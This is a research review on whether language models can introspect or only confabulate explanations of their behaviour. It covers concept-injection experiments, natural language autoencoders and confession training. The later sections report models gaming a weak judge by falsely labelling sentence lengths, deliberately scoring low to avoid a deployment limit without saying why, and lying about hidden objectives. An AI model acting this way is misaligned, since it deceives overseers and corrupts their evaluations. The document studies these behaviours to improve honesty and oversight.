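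1. He recorded a Claude model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. The remainder is a pattern for the concept of bread.
2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and that they might do so.
3. He added the pattern at one layer of the network: *new activation = old activation + strength × concept pattern*.
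4. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept. The order matters because an injection also makes a model more likely to write the word for the injected concept. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then announced that it had detected an injection. By then it could have learned this from its own text. In another, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

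With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. False alarms were common in some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less, and in models with only pretraining. The models with only pretraining did no better than chance overall. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that injections did not make it say yes more often.

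Success depended on the concept and the prompt. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

### A yes that means nothing

A model can appear to detect an injection because the injection pushes it toward the word "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model seemed to detect strong injections at the earliest layer with 97.3% accuracy. The researchers then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

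They measured how far the injection raised the model's internal score for "yes" relative to "no":

*net signal = shift on the injection question − shift on unrelated questions*

The net signal in that condition was 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03, and it stayed close to zero across all 40 combinations of layer and strength. The injection had made the model more likely to agree with anything.

Hahami and colleagues then used questions that the model could not answer correctly just by being biased toward "yes". They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities fell to chance when the injection was in later layers.

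So some information about the disturbance reaches the answer, but it is less clear that this is introspection. An injection in the first few layers changes how the model processes a sentence almost as if someone had altered the words, so the model could find the altered sentence the way a reader finds a misprint.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this kind of confusion. Some prompts told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, which made its state unusual without any injection. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often called these trials injections. When a third choice let them attribute the unusual state to the prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model could distinguish a disturbance inside the network from a strange instruction in the prompt.

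### Noticing that something happened without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the experiment that comes closest to the split-brain trials. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen trials without an injection. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

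"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses were mostly concrete, common and pleasant things, with no apparent relation to what the researchers had injected. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and its right ones often came later. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but its replies included the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Qwen's correct guesses therefore seem to have come mainly from the continuing injection pushing it toward the word.

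Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. In their view, the model does detect that something has happened, but then makes up what it was. P.S. similarly could see that he had chosen a shovel but had to make up the reason. His answer fitted both the shovel and the chicken, though, while "apple" fits nothing in the conversation. Of the shopper's four steps, the model seems to skip the plausibility check and accept the first candidate it generates.

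Qwen's reports of detecting injections call for caution because, at many layers, it said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials and said it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Both rates were lower than its rate for injections into itself, so some of the detection was real.

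*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected patterns. Later layers contain components, which the researchers call gates, that favor the answer "no". Components in earlier layers respond to injected patterns and suppress the gates, so the model no longer answers "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different components in later layers. Gemma therefore has some specialized machinery for this kind of self-report, but unlike Gazzaniga's interpreter, it registers a disturbance without producing an explanation for it.

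### Information that never reaches the answer

A split-brain patient's explanation is wrong because the speaking hemisphere never received information about the cause. A model can have the information until just before it answers and still not report it. In *Latent Introspection*, Qwen2.5 32B at first seemed almost unable to detect an injection from an earlier turn. Its average probability of answering "yes" was 0.3%, barely more than the 0.2% without an injection.

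The researchers then read off what the model would have answered at each of its 64 layers. Signs of the injection appeared from about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, but the last two or three layers sharply weakened them. A document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activations raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. With another prompt, the researchers had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Near the end of the network, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

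Some of the rise may reflect a general loss of confidence, since injections also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that already confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. But a general loss of confidence would not help the model pick "death" from a list.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found more evidence that models under-report what they can detect. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse certain requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. When they removed the activation pattern behind refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. For these models, "I don't notice anything" is weak evidence that there was nothing to report. A person whose hemispheres were still connected, but who habitually denied what passed between them, would be a better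 comparison than P.S.

### What would count as a route from state to report

A causal link from a state to its description, which Comsa, Shanahan and Lindsey all require, is only part of what a causal report needs. The state must also have caused the behavior. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and says that a gap in her employment was the reason. Researchers could weaken the model's internal representation of the gap without touching the application:

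- If the model now accepts her and no longer mentions the gap, the decision and the explanation probably depend on the same state.
- If it accepts her but would still cite the gap as the reason for a rejection, the explanation probably comes from somewhere else, such as a general belief about hiring.
- If it stops mentioning the gap but still rejects her, it was reporting something that it represented but that did not decide the case.

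Weakening an unrelated state should have none of these effects. Concept injection meets only part of this standard. It shows that a state can change a report, but the injected concept has not caused a decision for the model to explain.

Even a complete causal route from an internal state to a report could be very simple. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. The report would be accurate and the alteration would have caused it, but no part of the system would represent the system's own state. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know when to trust a report, but it matters more for claims that a model is aware of itself.

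In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared cause of choices and reports. They trained models to choose for invented characters with random preferences, a method from earlier work by Plunkett and colleagues. Early in training, Qwen3 32B chose well (its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82) but described its preferences badly (its reports correlated with its choices at about 0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

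The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. One model in each pair started from the early version and reported inaccurately, and the other started from the late version and reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

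In the accurate models, the weights at layer 38 mattered most for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. Layers run in order, so a report that forms at layer 38 can't use information that the model adds only at layer 49. This would be a disconnection like the one in split-brain patients. An experiment on the smaller Qwen3 14B supports this idea, because its reports improved when the researchers limited training to roughly the first quarter to half of its layers.

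All the accurate models started from the late version, so longer training could have raised the similarity for some other reason. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score does not prove that a particular model's reports are false. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer without drawing on the process that made the choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain themselves correctly often do the same.

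### The assistant character as an interpreter

Post-training teaches a model to write as a particular character, a helpful assistant that uses "I" and explains itself. This character is the most natural candidate for an interpreter because it answers questions about why the model produced an output and gives a single, coherent account of whatever the network has produced.

Some evidence suggests that the character matters. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a version of Gemma with only pretraining reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. A version with post-training could distinguish the two cases. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after training to imitate good replies. The topic of the pairs hardly mattered, so the training did not work by teaching facts about introspection.

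Gemma's reports were most reliable when it answered as the assistant in its usual chat format. Swapping or removing the roles made it detect fewer injections but caused no false alarms. When the researchers asked for a story about an AI reporting its internal state, or gave the speakers names, Gemma reported injections that had not happened.

Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that a model playing a character who introspects is not necessarily introspecting itself. A novelist can write a convincing diary for a fictional character, and the diary tells us little about the novelist's mind. She also argues that models base their self-reports on public text that would support the same judgment about another system. This second argument fits Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud well, but it doesn't fit the successful injection trials, in which the text was the same with and without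 the injection and only the activations differed.

A more basic objection to calling the assistant an interpreter is that the same weights produce both its behavior and its explanation of that behavior. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere was separate tissue, and it lacked the snow scene because surgery had cut its connection to the hemisphere that saw it. The assistant is not a separate part of the network, so no comparable cut separates it from the causes of its behavior.

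This objection is right about anatomy, but shared weights do not guarantee shared information. The inaccurate models that Atkinson and colleagues built also used one set of weights to make their choices and write their reports, yet the two tasks relied on different parts of those weights. We could call the assistant an interpreter because it produces the explanations, but we still would not know which information it lacks. Gazzaniga's hypothesis has predictive power because it specifies what information the interpreter is missing.

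Lindsey's results are also evidence against a single part of the model that explains its behavior. Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injected concepts when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through the network. When someone else had put a word in its reply, its judgment of whether it had meant to say that word was most sensitive to injections at a layer just past the middle. Lindsey concludes that different kinds of introspection probably use different mechanisms.

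### Do findings carry over from one model to another?

Some findings recur across models. Claude, Gemma and OLMo all needed post-training before they could distinguish real injections from false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, the signs of an injection faded in the last layers of all three models tested. Qwen and Llama both tend to say "apple", which was also one of the most common words in the false alarms of a version of Claude Opus 4.

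Other findings differ between models. The document about introspection that helped Qwen2.5 32B lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In Qwen2.5 32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to help it name the concept (a correlation of 0.68). In Llama and the larger Qwen2.5 72B, the correlation was about 0.2 and could be due to chance.

Within a model family, size alone can affect whether a model reports its preferences accurately. Among the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues trained in the same way, only the one with 32 billion parameters began to recover accurate reports. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well but tended to report the opposite of their preferences, and the researchers cannot explain why. Gemma 4 31B also learned to report accurately, without the long delay seen in Qwen.

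It seems fairly safe to assume that a new model's self-reports will also need post-training and depend on the prompt, but not that its success rate or its response to a particular prompt will be the same. None of these injection experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so the 20% success rate for Claude Opus 4.1 should not be used as an estimate of theirs. Split-brain research, by contrast, has studied few people, but they share most of their anatomy with everyone else.

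### An interpreter added from outside

Researchers can train an interpreter for a model that has no reliable one of its own. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, the method that Šekrst and Geld criticize. The method uses two networks, which both start as copies of the Claude model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes an English description of it. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation from that description alone.

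The researchers measure success by comparing the error with that of a system that always guesses the average activation:

*score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of guessing the average)*

The scores reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect copy, so the descriptions contained enough information to remove 60 to 80% of the error.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer writes fluently because the researchers first trained it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalized it for drifting too far from that style.

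The method has produced useful leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the descriptions long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate trace of its computation supported this.

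The descriptions also contain many false details. One description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right, as were claims that recurred at several neighboring words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this rate only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself, and not for claims about what the model was thinking.

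Šekrst and Geld argue that this gap follows from what the training rewards. A description might include two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. If so, someone could delete the second, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the reward, as long as the new words did not shift the reconstruction.

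The researchers' own test fits this argument. Deleting true claims about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on a related topic also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor rewards words that land close to the right activation, whether or not they are true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is similarly cautious, calling descriptions "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody has an independent record of the underlying computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, makes a stronger claim, presenting the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

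The verbalizer has nearly the reverse of P.S.'s problem. His speaking hemisphere could see what he did but not what had caused it. The verbalizer receives a state that may be a cause, but it has no access to the conversation or to what the model does next, and it reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anything it says about what the state is for is therefore an inference, which may be fluent and sensible, like P.S.'s explanation about the chicken shed.

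Researchers can check such an inference by changing the state. In one test, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The descriptions mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that the state influenced the choice. The researchers describe the state as a belief, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it could instead be a representation of the instructions.

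## Why people confabulate and why models do

People who don't know why they did something can say so. P.S. could have said that he had no idea why his left hand had picked a shovel, and the shoppers could have said the same about their choice of stockings. Psychologists and philosophers have often tried to explain why people answer anyway, and why they favor some kinds of reason over others, by looking at how an explanation benefits the person who gives it. A language model has no obvious need for these benefits, but its training rewards some kinds of answer more than others.

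### What a reason does for the person giving it

Bortolotti's simplest explanation is that people do not admit ignorance because they are unaware of it. A shopper may never have heard of position effects, or may find it absurd that they apply to stockings. In other cases, a motive keeps people from admitting ignorance. Bortolotti imagines a company director who has learned about unconscious bias at a workshop but sees herself as fair. The director still attributes her choice of Tim over Arya to Tim's confidence and experience, although Arya interviewed just as well and had just as much experience.

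A made-up reason can also benefit the person who gives it. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it was softer can see herself as competent, which is harder if she attributes her choice to the pair's position on the table. Giving reasons also makes separate choices look like the result of stable preferences. Preferences shift with circumstances, but Bortolotti cites research in which graduates who played down their own inconsistency felt better about their job search and were more likely to get desirable offers.

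Other people expect reasons too. "I don't know" can sound like "no reason" and end the conversation. A stated reason gives others something to question. In an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, participants read about a brother and sister who slept together once, used two forms of birth control and came to no harm. Most participants said this was wrong but struggled to say why. Some mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, which the story had ruled out.

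Bortolotti does not claim that people confabulate in order to get these benefits, which may be side effects rather than causes. Much of the research she cites concerns confidence and self-enhancement in general, so the link to confabulation is partly her own inference. She also recognizes drawbacks, since a shopper who attributes her choice of stockings to their softness ends up with a false belief about the stockings as well as about herself.

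Another proposed motive is to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behavior conflicts with their attitudes. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) describes a typical case. A person who opposes government-funded healthcare agrees to help someone by writing an argument for it, and afterward views it more favorably. Her view changes little if her employer ordered her to write it, because the order explains why she did. If she later says that she wrote the argument because she likes the policy, she reverses cause and effect, like the students who thought a teacher's accent had made them dislike him.

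Psychologists disagree about how this change happens. According to self-perception theory, the change doesn't require discomfort, because the writer notices what she has written and infers that she must believe it, much as an observer would.

### Reasons as commitments

Some philosophers think stating a reason is partly making a promise. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to treat other inexperienced applicants the same way and will criticize her if she doesn't. She is therefore under pressure to make the explanation true of her later decisions, even if it was false of this one. A study by Strandberg and colleagues fits this view. The researchers tricked people into thinking they had taken the opposite side on a political issue. Many still favored that side a week later, especially those who had given reasons for it.

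The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that AI explanations don't play this regulating role. He considers a program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and a second program that explains the predictions. Suppose the second program cites a prisoner's age when the first one really used ethnicity. The explanation will stay false until a programmer corrects it, because the second program can't change how the first one works. A judge who cited age would feel some pressure to rely on age in later cases. Peters thinks people often but not always live up to the reasons they give, and he concludes only that human explanations are sometimes more trustworthy than AI ones.

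In a chatbot, unlike the systems Peters describes, the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. Once a model has written that an applicant lacked experience, that sentence is in the context window and can affect how the model judges the next applicant. But this influence normally ends with the conversation, and nobody holds the model to its earlier explanation in the next one. The influence can also be weak within a conversation, since the median model in Wu's experiment abandoned its choice in 91.4% of trials when a user disagreed.

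### Confabulation without a motive

People can confabulate without trying to protect their self-image or ease discomfort. If they couldn't, we might expect models to confabulate much less. Nisbett and Wilson kept most of their studies low in ego-involvement, so that little in them threatened how participants saw themselves, and people still gave false explanations. Bortolotti accepts that appearing competent may not matter much when the choice is between stockings. To confabulate by plausible inference, a person needs only a question about causes, some general beliefs to draw on, and no access to the real cause. A language model can fail in the same way without any motive.

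Motives may still affect which wrong answer a person gives. Suppose the director preferred Tim partly because she interviewed him last and partly because of prejudice. She might overlook both causes because neither sounds like a good reason, but she would probably resist the suggestion of prejudice more strongly. If models have no such motives, they may be wrong as often as people are but tend to give different wrong answers.

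### What pushes a model's account in one direction

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human explanations, so its mistaken self-reports should make it sound too much like a person. People also misapply general theories when they explain themselves, but those theories are about people. A model's errors should be largest where it works least like a person, as in mental arithmetic, and should include claims about events that cannot have happened, such as having read a poem aloud. Imitation could also produce self-serving excuses in a model with no self-regard, because people write so many of them.

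Scoring can make a model too ready to answer. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that tests of factual knowledge often reward a guess over "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. A penalty for wrong answers changes this:

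*expected score of a guess = chance of being right − chance of being wrong × penalty*

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

If the habit of guessing carries over to self-reports, a model should name a specific cause even when it has no information about the real one, whether or not the cause it names is flattering. The shoppers rarely admitted ignorance either, but they apparently had no sign that they were guessing, whereas a model may have one. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities. The model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen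 wrong one about 88% of the time. Better scoring could teach a model to express this uncertainty, but it would not have told the shoppers what had influenced them.

Training on approval from users and raters should push a model's explanations toward what the listener wants to hear. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that models can become too agreeable when this signal is too strong. When experimenters suggested to shoppers that an item's position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it. A model trained to please should tend to make the opposite error and accept such a suggestion, even if position had no effect and accepting it makes the model look foolish. Researchers could test this by suggesting unflattering causes that they know had no effect.

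Developers also train models on what to say about themselves, including whether they have feelings. This should produce stock answers that stay the same when the model's internal state changes. Whether those answers claim too much or too little will depend on what the developer chose to teach. Training may teach a model to deny too much. Gemma reported far more injected concepts after researchers removed the activation pattern behind its refusals. People learn stock answers too, such as "fine" in reply to "how are you?", but they usually know the answer is a formality.

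These pressures often favor the same answer. For example, people explaining a sum write that they carried the one, and this answer is also definite and clear to users. When Claude says it carried the one, we therefore cannot tell from its account which pressure produced it.

### Does a model defend its own answers?

Two studies from 2025 found behavior that looks more like the result of a human motive. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also gave another model's accuracy and supposed answer, which matched the first model's answer, opposed it or was hidden. The first model then made its final choice.

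After receiving advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted its answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. But when the prompt credited the first answer to a different model, visibility made no significant difference (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden). Kumaran and colleagues attribute the model's tendency to keep its own visible answer to a drive for self-consistency, like the one that leads people to value an option more after choosing it.

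Sticking to its own answer is hard to defend as good reasoning, because a model's earlier answer gives it no new evidence about the city, whereas another model's answer might. Gemma also wasn't simply copying what it saw. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It rejected the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its real answer in only 8.8%.

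Other results from the same study do not look like self-protection. A person defending a belief would more likely discount opposing advice, but Gemma overreacted to it. Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal reasoner that weighs new evidence by the rules of probability. When Gemma's answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it would have moved the ideal reasoner's, while the effect of supporting advice was close to ideal. Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice when its answer was visible.

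Lehr and colleagues adapted the classic dissonance experiment for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against the Russian president Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated topic, and then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. The prompt told it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge, but its ratings moved toward the position it had argued.

A second study repeated this 900 times. Half the prompts told the model that it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful. The other half told it which to write. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

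| Essay | No choice | Supposed free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Ratings after the two kinds of Putin essay differed by 2.32 with the supposed choice and by 1.76 without it, so about three-quarters of the effect did not depend on choice. In people, removing the choice usually removes most of the effect. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of the shift may come from having the essay in the context window, but they argue that this cannot explain the additional shift when the prompt offered a choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain it either. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o has developed something analogous to a human self.

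They also report that these effects are far larger than those in people, but they measured each effect relative to how much the ratings varied within a group. Repeated answers from one model probably vary less than answers from many people, which would make the model's effects look larger.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that no experiment could rule out the context window as an explanation, since everything a model writes depends on it. Seemingly irrelevant wording can have large, surprising effects, and offering the model a choice may be another example. Cummins and colleagues also found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answer that they claimed only that the model mimics dissonance,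 not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence.

The finding about authorship is a good reason to doubt that the basic shift involves a self, but it doesn't explain the effect of choice. Researchers could offer the model a free choice but credit the essay to someone else in the prompt. If the offer still made the essay more persuasive, the model's sense of having chosen to write it could not be the reason.

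Authorship mattered for Gemma's latitude answers but apparently not for GPT-4o's essays. This may be because an essay contains arguments that could persuade any reader, while a bare "b" can influence a reader only as someone's answer.

Imitation could explain the results of both studies. In the text that models learn from, people usually stand by what they have said and think well of what they have chosen. A model that continues such text would do the same, even without any discomfort or self-image. But imitation could explain almost anything a model does, because human writing contains a precedent for nearly all of it. To test this explanation, researchers could have a model write a story in which a character answers a question and then hears opposing advice. If the model is imitating people, the character should stick to the answer as firmly as the assistant does. If the bias comes from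 a motive to protect the assistant's own identity, it should be weaker in the character.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

If training encourages false self-reports, developers could try rewarding honest ones. In December 2025 OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 Thinking that it had trained to confess its shortcomings:

1. The model answers a request and receives the usual score for its answer.
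2. A new message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
3. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a fault cannot lower the score for the original answer.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the model would have left a higher share of its violations unconfessed. If it had broken instructions half the time, for example, that share would be about 9%.

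OpenAI also tested whether a model would learn to cheat on its confessions. It trained the model on tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and scored the answers with a weak judge that could not count words reliably. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. An equally weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

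*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the odds to explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance. Cheating then earns more reward on average. When the model confesses, the judge might still accept a lie half the time, but a true admission is easy to support with evidence. If the judge accepts the true admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

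In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but it made a model that had misbehaved more likely to admit outright that it had failed instead of saying it was unsure.

The results seemed to get worse on one test in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

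In another comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either the chain of thought or the confession and had it look for influences such as a planted hint. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession. This did not surprise the researchers, because they had designed confessions to report broken rules rather than influences.

### Why honesty is not enough

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty cannot make a model report information it can't access when it writes the report. Suppose a hint changed half of a model's answers, and the model has no information when it writes its explanations that distinguishes those answers from the rest. However strongly we reward it for honesty, it can only guess which answers the hint changed.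 At best, it could learn to say that it can't tell, but only if that scores better than guessing.

The judge may not know the true cause either. OpenAI's judge can score a confession without being told whether the model broke an instruction, because it can check the evidence the model gives. If the model was told to write a 12-word sentence and wrote 14 words, the judge can count them. But a judge cannot learn why a model preferred one of two summaries by rereading them. It would have to decide whether the model's explanation sounded plausible, and could reward the kind of error that Nisbett and Wilson described.

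Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on activations from its original answer, which an outside monitor cannot. They have not yet tested whether this helps. They propose checking whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's, which would be a version of the observer test.

Training can sometimes usefully connect a model's reports to its behavior, as when Llama 3.1 70B learned to predict its own answers. But in that case the researchers knew the correct predictions and could train the model on them. Rewarding a model for sounding honest does not provide that information.

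### When a model withholds the truth

Some models have the relevant information and misreport it anyway. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then questioned them about hidden objectives. They measured how well the questioning detected these objectives with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed objectives and false alarms. The score rose from 0 before the honesty training, when the model lied, to 0.98 afterward. Further questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the objectives' details, compared with none before the training.

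Training a model to admit factual mistakes could not have taught it what its hidden objective was, so it must already have had that information. This suggests a way to distinguish withholding from confabulation. If general honesty training greatly improves a model's self-reports, the model was probably withholding information. If it doesn't, the model may lack access to the truth or may still be lying.

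Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that this training leads models to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to the training questions. During training, the model had to lie half the time before confessing. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this problem by training a separate honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is inactive while the model writes its main answer, so training it cannot change how the model normally behaves.

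A theory of sincere error does not cover strategic misreporting. Confabulation depends on what information is missing and what sounds plausible, so changing the consequences of reporting the truth should make little difference. A strategic report should change when the truth would interfere with the model's objective, or when the model can tell that nobody can check. Confession training may offer little protection in the second case, because a judge can easily confirm a fault the model admits but would have to find a concealed one itself before penalizing it.
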